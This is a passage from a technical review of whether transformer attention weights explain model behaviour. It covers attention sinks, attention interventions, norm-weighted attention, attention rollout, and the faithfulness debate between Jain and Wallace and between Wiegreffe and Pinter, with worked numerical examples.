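The researchers choose $\gamma$ for each model and task using a small separate set of examples. The invented head from the first section put 0.60 of its attention on a sink and 0.34 on the correct path. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the sink's weight falls to 0.30, the other weights grow by a factor of 1.75, and the correct path's share rises to about 0.60. The edges keep the same order by attention weight, but the head's output now contains more information from the graph and less from the sink.

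This changed the models' accuracy on a set of nine graph tasks, with no further training:

| Model | Average over nine tasks | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.5% → 21.4% | 3.0% → 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% → 35.2% | 1.8% → 1.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.1% → 19.5% | 1.8% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.4% → 36.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.2% → 29.8% | 2.5% → 3.7% |

The gains are evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers changed only the attention weights. Most of the gains came from tasks such as deciding whether a graph contains a cycle, where Qwen3-8B went from 39.5% to 90.5%. Shortest-path accuracy stayed below 4% for every model, so there was little successful path-finding to explain.

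It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the heads that match the graph. The results above come from changing every head in the layers that contain matching heads. When the researchers changed only the matching heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles fell to 14.3%. Changing all heads in all layers raised it to 81.0%. But on another task, deciding whether a graph is bipartite, the same change left Llama-3.1-8B with almost no correct answers.

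Some of the improvement may have come from helping the model respond in the required format, which doesn't involve graph structure. On a yes-or-no question about molecules and HIV, the unmodified Qwen3-8B was right 0.3% of the time, and the intervention raised this to 67.0%. A score so far below chance suggests that the unmodified model often failed to give a usable answer.

The intervention made little difference to models that other researchers had fine-tuned on graph problems. For one of them, GraphWiz-LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.9%. *SLASH the Sink* suggests that fine-tuning had already directed their attention to the graph. Even so, these models found the shortest path only 23% to 31% of the time.

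### Attention to a map before and after fine-tuning

Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025), in *From Building Blocks to Planning*, looked at how fine-tuning changes attention in a spatial task. The prompt contains two shapes drawn in text characters, and the model has to turn one into the other by moving, rotating or resizing it in up to five steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12,000 single-step examples, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine the steps.

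The attention analysis compares the original model with the one fine-tuned on single steps, using query-key scores from the rows for the answer tokens, averaged over all heads in each of the 28 layers. The scores differed most in the middle layers, especially 16 and 20. There, the fine-tuned model attended more to the characters used to draw the map, such as the "#" that marks a shape's boundary and the "*" at the ends of each row.

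But the fine-tuned model was slightly worse at planning. The table gives the average reward on 100 new problems, excluding a bonus for success. The maximum is 2.7. In the updated setting, the model receives the new map after each move. In the fixed setting, it receives only the original map and a list of its moves.

| Model | Updated map | Fixed map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Fine-tuned on single steps | −0.068 | −0.120 |
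| Original with reinforcement learning | 1.626 | −0.216 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 2.457 | 1.717 |

So planning performance dropped slightly as attention to the map increased. Tahmasbi and colleagues see the shift in attention as evidence of more structured internal reasoning, and the fine-tuned model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. But they didn't analyse attention in the final model, which could plan. Their comparison links single-step training to a change in attention, but doesn't show whether attention changed further when the model learned to put steps together.

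The averaged scores are also taken before the softmax, so they aren't attention weights. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so one model can have higher raw scores than another without attending more to the map.

### Predicting mistakes from attention patterns

If attention reflects how a model reaches its answer, it might also show when the answer is wrong. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tested this on code instead of paths. They had StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters fill in missing parts of Java programs, such as a variable name, a text string or the end of a line.

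AP-MAE, an image model, receives half of an attention pattern as an image and learns to reconstruct the rest. The trained model converts any pattern into a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers group each head's patterns into clusters of similar ones. A classifier then predicts whether the next token will be correct, using only the cluster label for each head. There are 720 labels for the smallest StarCoder2 model and 1,920 for the largest.

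The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Half of the examples were correct completions and half errors, so guessing would give 50%. The classifier did best on line endings, at just over 70% for the largest model, and its accuracy was at the lower end for variable names and text strings.

In ordinary use, a model's correct and incorrect answers are rarely so evenly balanced. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 tokens right, and a classifier recognises 70% of the correct tokens and 70% of the errors. It would flag 140 of the 200 errors but also 240 correct tokens, so only 37% of the tokens it flagged would be errors. If it recognised 55% of each, the figure would be 23%, barely above the 20% expected from flagging tokens at random. Assuming that every token is correct would be right 80% of the time, more often than either classifier. Attention patterns in these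 models predict errors better than chance, but for most tasks only weakly.

Katzy and colleagues then tested whether the heads that mattered most to the classifier also affect the output. They set the contributions of between 1 and 800 heads to zero and reran 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best net gain (answers corrected minus answers spoiled) was 271, for line endings in the largest model. This appears to be the source of the paper's reported 13.6% improvement, since 271 is 13.6% of 2,000.

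The balanced sample matters for this figure too, because a model that normally gets 80% of line endings right has four times as many correct answers to lose as errors to fix. With a net gain of 271, the intervention would lower that model's overall accuracy if it spoiled more than about 90 of the 1,000 correct answers in the sample. For text strings, the largest net gain was 112.

Removing too many of these heads made performance collapse. In the smallest model, this took 100 or 200 heads for text strings and 200 or 400 for line endings, depending on whether the classifier had associated the heads with errors or with correct answers. Beyond that point, every answer was wrong. Removing random heads, or heads the classifier had made little use of, caused a more gradual decline.

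The experiment therefore shows that the heads that help to predict errors have a causal effect, but their role is harder to interpret. Removing a few heads associated with errors improved accuracy on line endings, but so did removing a few associated with correct answers. A head whose attention pattern accompanies correct answers may not help to produce them. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete within the model and that removing some heads settles the competition, but they say this needs more research.

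### From single-task models to large ones

A small model trained on one task can solve it differently from a language model that learned it along with everything else. One example is the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research found that GPT-2 small does this through several kinds of attention heads that pass information from one to the next. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that, for small transformers trained only on a symbolic version of the task, a single layer with two heads was enough for a perfect score.

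Path-finding may differ in the same way. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues shows that a transformer can learn backward chaining, but a pretrained model may already have other circuits that carry out part of the task. The closest similarity so far is the tree-shaped attention that Li and colleagues found, but they had also fine-tuned their language models on the task.

Even if a large model did chain backward, its attention might not show it clearly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that dozens of attention components can be involved when one internal feature influences another. A single step along a path could therefore be spread over many heads, none of which would produce the bright, isolated cells seen in the tree model. Averaging over heads, as Hou, Yin, Tahmasbi and their colleagues all did, can also hide a step that happens in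 one head. If one head out of 32 puts all its weight on D-F and the others put none there, the average weight on D-F is about 0.03.

A limited search of papers published since September 2025 found no study that traces a complete path through the attention of a frontier model. Outside researchers usually can't read the attention weights of the most capable commercial models, such as GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues tested.

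## What an attention weight leaves out

A model's attention weights show only part of what its heads do. A weight is the share of its attention that one position gives to another, and it doesn't measure the length or content of the vector the head copies, or how later layers use that vector. A head can put most of its weight on a token and copy almost nothing from it, or mark a token as important by giving it no weight.

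### Why heads put weight on a sink

Attention sinks are the most common case of high weight with little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them and stresses that a token must both receive a large weight and carry little information to be a sink. The sink is usually the first token, though strong delimiters can be sinks too. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads.

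The softmax explains much of this, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head should write nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a simple task. Each sequence contains a start token without content, ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero.

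If the head attended to ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero. But the head uses those same vectors to compute the average at the trigger, so the weight has to go to the start token instead. Ran-Milo proves that as a one-layer model's error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger. In deeper models, this must happen in at least one layer at some position. The sinks also appeared in trained models, and they disappeared when the softmax was replaced by ReLU attention, which allows all the weights to be zero.

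A path model can have idle heads too. In the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues, short chains are complete before layer 6, but the layer-6 head's attention weights must still sum to 1 because of the softmax. The theorem covers only the trigger task, so it doesn't prove that such a head must use a sink.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the sink in GPT-2 depends on the first position rather than the token there. Tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Blanking out the first token's embedding barely changed this average (0.561), but replacing the first position's encoding with the second's reduced it to 0.017.

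The causal mask also contributes to attention sinks. It lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention never mixes other tokens into its vector. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself too. In Llama-2-7b, the share of heads that gave this position an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.7% to 84%. In Mistral-7B, it rose only from 4% to 15%. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without some parts of GPT-2's circuit still have sinks, so different architectures probably form them in different ways.

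### Correcting path share for a sink

Suppose the prompt of the running example begins with a marker, and a head at the final position distributes its weight as follows:

| Tokens | Weight | Weight without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.40 | |
| Edges on the correct path | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Other edges | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The raw path share is 0.45, just below the baseline of 0.5, which suggests that the head slightly avoids the path. Excluding the marker's weight leaves a total of 0.60, so the path share rises to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, and the head appears to favour the path strongly.

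The correction discards information about how active the head is. A second head might put 0.98 on the marker, 0.015 on path edges and 0.005 on the other edges. Its corrected path share is also 0.75, but it gives the edges only a thirtieth of the weight the first head gives them. A researcher who reports a corrected share should therefore also report the total weight on the edges.

Leaving out the sink is safest when its vector can't contain information about the graph. A fixed opening marker meets this condition under a causal mask, because its vector is the same for every prompt. The models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* have no causal mask, so even their first position can collect information from the whole graph.

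The original version of the running example has no marker, so its first token is the C in C-E, and a sink there would look like attention to the wrong branch. Excluding that token changes the baseline to 0.55, because six of the 11 remaining edge tokens belong to the path.

Sinks can also form after the first token (*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, 2025), so dropping only that token may not be enough. Later positions need more care because they can hold information about the graph. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink. One has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it writes almost nothing. The other is a hub from which the model broadcasts content, and its value vector is about as long as an ordinary token's.

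*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over whether a sink is a null position or stores information that the model collects later. The register tokens in the tree model do store such information, so removing one from the path share as if it were an empty sink would leave out part of the search.

A short value vector is some evidence that a sink is empty, but it isn't conclusive. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that in models that process sound and video as well as text, the sink adds a shared bias to the outputs of all tokens. Removing the dominant dimensions of the sink's key vectors reduced attention to the sink and made the models perform worse.

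Removing a sink from a calculation also differs from removing it from the model. The correction above divides the sink's weight among the edges in proportion to the weight they already have, and *SLASH the Sink* intervenes on language models in much the same way. But in the full-attention vision-language models studied in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing a sink in the image moved its attention to the text sink instead of the relevant part of the image, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

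Some newer models add a gate that can reduce a head's output to zero, which removes the need for a sink. Their attention maps may look cleaner, but a large weight doesn't show that anything reached the residual stream, because the gate may have been closed.

### The size of the copied vector

The length of the copied vector matters for ordinary tokens as well as sinks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

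$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O v_j$$

and measure the contribution of token $j$ by the length of the whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. This is norm-weighted attention.

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the F in D-F and 0.2 to the E in C-E. If the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ has a length of 1 at F and 6 at E, the contributions are

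$$0.8 \times 1 = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$$

The head's attention map has a path share of 0.8, but the correct path makes up only 0.4 of the summed lengths, so the wrong branch contributes more.

Differences this large are possible but unusual in BERT, the pretrained language model that Kobayashi and colleagues examined on 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head with the greatest variation, the longest transformed vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22% of the mean.

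Vector length mattered most for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Many heads gave it a large weight, but its transformed vector tended to be short when its weight was high (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). An attention map therefore greatly exaggerated the separator's contribution. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity correlated strongly with vector length (0.75) but hardly at all with attention weight (0.06).

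Norm-weighted attention still ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions largely cancel when the head adds them. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks systematically point against those of other tokens, so a sink can suppress information as well as absorb unused weight. Length also doesn't show how a vector affects the prediction. In the running example, a head could write a long vector that raises the logits of B and C equally, which would not help the model choose between them.

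### Positions that hold information from other tokens

After the first layer, a position may hold information from many tokens. In the tree model, for example, the position for F also holds information about D. Attention maps label each position with only its original token, so the labels become a less reliable guide to what the position holds in higher layers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace attention back to the original tokens with a method called attention rollout. To account for the residual stream, they mix the attention matrix $W$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of the vector that stays in place:

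$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I$$

They then multiply these matrices from the first layer up to the layer of interest.

Take only three tokens, D, F and A, where D-F is an edge and A is the final position. In layer 1, F attends entirely to D and the other two tokens attend to themselves. In layer 2, A attends entirely to F and the other two attend to themselves. With rows and columns in the order D, F, A, the adjusted matrices are

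$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row belongs to the final position. The layer 2 attention map gives D no weight there, but rollout gives it 0.25 because D reached the final position through F. Rollout also gives F 0.25. A deduction head would copy D and not F, but another head with the same attention weights might do the opposite. Rollout can't distinguish these two heads because it doesn't use the value and output matrices.

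Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared these changes with the attention from the token that the model uses for classification. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, averaged over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

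| Attention measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Rollout was much better than raw attention in the higher layers, where information from different positions is more mixed. But in a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, both measures correlated only weakly with a gradient-based importance score. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

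Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and assumes that every layer keeps exactly half of the existing vector. Abnar and Zuidema average over the heads for simplicity and caution that their method makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of how attention passes information along under the rollout approximation, which may differ from how the model's internal vectors change.

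A causal mask introduces another bias. If each of three tokens attends uniformly to itself and the tokens before it, two layers of rollout attribute 0.32 of the last token to the first token and 0.24 to the second. The first token scores higher only because it has more routes to the last token. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a causal mask and recommend normalising for this effect in models with one. Without normalisation, rollout would favour edges near the beginning of the prompt, whether or not they are on the path.

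Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer, so it can't show that an edge supports B but counts against C. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by combining attention with gradients and relevance scores, which produces a separate map for each answer. But the method removes negative contributions, and in a path task, evidence against a wrong branch may determine the choice.

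### Attention to "a" because of Zambia

Token labels can be misleading, as an example from a large language model shows. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an Anthropic tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool breaks attention scores into features, which are patterns in the model's internal vectors that researchers can often associate with a concept.

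In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pair that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, but an earlier head had attended from it to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at its position. The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together, so it could match Ivory Coast with the Zambian information stored at "a".

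Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing Ivory Coast with other places. The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with Zambia and to 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so Zambia does suppress the attention, but something about Ivory Coast makes the attention unusually strong. The swaps changed only the country the head attends from. The evidence that the earlier head supplied the Zambian feature comes from examining what that head writes, and the paper doesn't report removing its output.

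If an earlier head stored a partial route at an unimportant word in this way, norm-weighted attention would miss it just as path share does, because both measures identify a position by its original token.

### Heads that mark a token by ignoring it

Some heads give little weight to the tokens that matter to the answer, although readers usually take a large weight as a sign that a token matters. The tree model's lookahead heads, for example, ignore the edges that leave the current node. If the model is at A in the running example, such a head would attend to B-D, C-E, D-F and E-G, and ignore A-B and A-C, the two edges that the model has to choose between. Two of the four edges it attends to are on the path, so with equal weights its path share would be 0.5, the same as the baseline.

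These heads still affect the choice through the edges they do attend to. If each of those edges adds 1 to the logit of its source and subtracts 1 from that of its target, the totals are:

| Node | Raised as a source | Lowered as a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| D | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| E | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| G | 0 | −1 | −1 |

B and C score highest because the head did not attend to the edges that end at them. If C were a leaf, its total would be 0 and B would score highest. Brinkmann and colleagues found that nodes already in the route also lower their own logits, which probably makes the model less likely to visit them again.

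*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports a more extreme case. In some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that exception. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose four tokens have value vectors with a single 1, each in a different place. A head that attends equally to the first, second and fourth writes

$$(0.33,\ 0.33,\ 0,\ 0.33)$$

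The head gave the third token a weight of zero, and that zero identifies the token. Setting the weight to zero in an experiment would change nothing, but raising it would have an effect.

Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, although one of the five is elsewhere. In the head that linked Ivory Coast to Zambia, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities in 98% of the sentences, the reverse of the usual pattern.

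The QK circuit produces this reversal. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities were somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices were applied, the similarity was −0.47 for a country's own cities and close to zero for foreign ones, so the head attended more to foreign cities than to the country's own. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think they have explained only part of what the head does.

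A path-finding head could likewise attend only to the wrong branch. In the running example, its path share would be 0 on every graph, and it would identify the correct branch as reliably as a head with a path share of 1. A search for high path shares would miss it, so researchers should look for consistent differences from the baseline in both directions.

### Averages and selected heads

Averaging can hide both kinds of head. If one head has a path share of 1 and another has 0, their average is 0.5, the same as the baseline. The average suggests that neither head has found the path, even though both separate the two branches perfectly.

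Choosing the best head creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and each puts all its weight on one random edge. In a graph like the running example, that edge has a 50% chance of being on the path. The chance of this happening on ten graphs in a row is 1 in 1,024 for each head, so a researcher who searches all the heads should expect to find about one with a perfect path share. With 20 graphs, the expected number drops to about 0.001. Real heads don't attend to edges independently at random, so these figures are only a guide. A simple precaution is to choose the head on one set of graphs and measure its path share on another. If the head was only lucky, its path share would fall to about 0.5.

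Kobayashi and colleagues used the attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with a German one, then compared the results with matches made by people. With attention weights, the error rate averaged 68.5% across layers but was 29.8% in the best layer. That layer matched words fairly well, but identifying it required the human matches.

They also tried selecting the layer with the largest average norm-weighted attention, a rule that doesn't need the correct matches. This layer had an error rate of 25.0%, as good as the best layer by that measure. The rule was less reliable for single heads. Over five training runs, four of the chosen heads had error rates between 23.6% and 25.7%, but the fifth had 77.5%, so a single run could have given either result.

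The rule also depended on how the researchers defined a match. The results above compare the German word with the English word the model has just received as input. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead used the English word the model was about to output, the chosen layer had an error rate of 83.0%, worse than the average layer's 62.9%.

### Heads with several jobs

Even a head that passes a test on new graphs may do other things on other inputs. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. To do this, it attends from one line break to an earlier one. In ordinary text, it also connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as the "1" and "776" of 1776. The head's internal vectors formed separate clusters for these three jobs,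 which suggests that the jobs are distinct.

This could affect a path experiment that uses numbers as node names. If a node is called 1776, the head would attend from the second part of the name to the first, wherever the node is in the graph. When the node is on the correct path, this attention would count towards the path share, although it has nothing to do with the route.

A head studied on one task can also have a single, broader function. Earlier work described another head in the same model as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues now think it finds whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, though they aren't fully convinced this is a single function. A head that finds the next node in a path task might be doing the same thing, in which case "path-finding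 head" would be too narrow a name.

Attention patterns may not show the limits of what a head does either. The line-width head seemed to handle all years from 1000 to 1999, because the tokenizer splits them the same way. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

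## The dispute over attention as explanation

Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights can explain a model's answers, given how much the weights leave out. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what an explanation should do. The best-known experiments used recurrent networks that classify text, so their results don't transfer directly to a transformer that finds paths.

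### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to keep such criteria separate and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict. The causal scrubbing score for the deduction heads in the tree model is a measure of degree.

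In the running example, an attention map that highlights A-B, B-D and D-F is plausible because a person would solve the task by following those edges. It would look just as plausible if the model had found B by another method.

An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues shows that a model can depend on a token that receives little attention. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in its survey of the dispute. Pruthi's team trained several networks, including the transformer BERT, on gender-biased data in which the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. They added a term to the training loss that penalised attention to those words. The models kept using the words, but their attention maps no longer showed this reliance, which misled people into thinking the models were unbiased. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the experiment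 doesn't show that hidden reliance is common.

### Two requirements for a faithful explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that attention weights are usually not faithful. Their argument rests on two premises about what a faithful explanation requires:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Substantially different weights should lead to a different output.

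Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the classifier receives only the average. For comparison, they trained a simpler model without the recurrent part, so each vector depends on only one word. The data covered seven two-way classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, as well as question answering and a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

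To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure deletes a word and records how much the output changes. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which, when there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

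where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. The table gives mean values for some of the datasets, with a range where the predicted classes differ.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple model | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
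|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On the film reviews, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. Agreement was much higher in the simple model. Jain and Wallace suggest that the BiLSTM causes the lower agreement, because the vector at each word can contain information from the whole text.

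For the second premise, they kept the trained model's word vectors and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, which often made little difference to the prediction. Then they searched for adversarial attention, the most different set of weights that leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. In its simplest form, the search is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)) \le \epsilon$$

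Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights, $\tilde\alpha$ is the alternative, and $\hat y$ is the output. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. Jain and Wallace allowed a TVD of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of attention weights. It ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for weights that fall on entirely different tokens.

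The search often found alternative attention weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, a few words usually gave strong evidence for it, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

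### Do measures of importance have to agree?

The first premise assumes that gradients and deletions are good standards for judging attention, although Jain and Wallace say that neither is a ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods. According to Bibal and colleagues, it found only slight agreement among the methods in general and rejects consistency between them as a test. Attention's disagreement with another method would then be weak evidence against attention in particular. But on most of Jain and Wallace's datasets, the gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

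The comparison also mixes two levels, because deleting a word changes the input text, while an attention weight applies to the vector at that word. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this by erasing vectors at the attention layer. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the part of the model after the attention layer. Their models classified texts into five or ten categories. Some used attention over words, and others used a final attention layer over sentences.

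Erasing the vector with the highest attention weight nearly always affected the output at least as much as erasing one chosen at random, but the difference was often small. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, the decision changed after erasing the highest-weighted sentence but not after erasing the random one in only 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision. A topic may be clear from several sentences, so losing one may not change the decision.

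Serrano and Smith then erased vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. If attention ranked the vectors by importance, this should have taken few erasures. They repeated the test with the vectors ordered by the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

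In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. These results match the contrast between the BiLSTM and the simple model. They suggest that attention weights become a poorer guide to the original words as each vector takes in more information from other words, which happened in the higher layers of Abnar and Zuidema's transformer.

Later accounts sometimes overstate what Serrano and Smith found. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. The original paper concludes only that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and often not the best one.

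### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the results on the first premise but reject the argument from the second because they deny that a valid explanation has to be unique. A film review averages 179 words, and a classifier that reduces that many weighted vectors to one number can reach the same number with many different sets of weights. The trained model still used a particular set, even if others would have worked.

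Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to how Jain and Wallace found the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any attention layer could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore propose four tests that take more of the model into account, and try them on BiLSTMs for binary classification.

The first test replaces learned attention with uniform weights and retrains the model. If performance hardly changes, the task doesn't need learned attention and is poorly suited to studying it. The table gives F1 scores.

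| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (short film-review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets for this reason and kept SST as a borderline case. The hockey-or-baseball data had also produced some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, so those correlations are weak evidence about models whose performance depends on attention.

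Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each model from different random starting weights to measure how much attention varies without adversarial training. On SST, the patterns were surprisingly stable. On the Diabetes dataset, they already varied a lot for texts that the model classified as negative, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

*Frozen weights in a diagnostic model.* The third test takes the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and gives them to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. Its F1 scores, including a row for weights from the fourth test, were:

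| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's weights were more useful than those that the simple network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary.

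*Adversarial training.* The last test trains a whole new model to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. Unlike the earlier search, this produces one set of parameters that must work for every text.

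Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such adversaries on all four remaining datasets. The adversaries' attention differed from the original model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4, while their F1 scores stayed level with the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, but they also find that searching text by text had made attention seem much freer to vary than it is.

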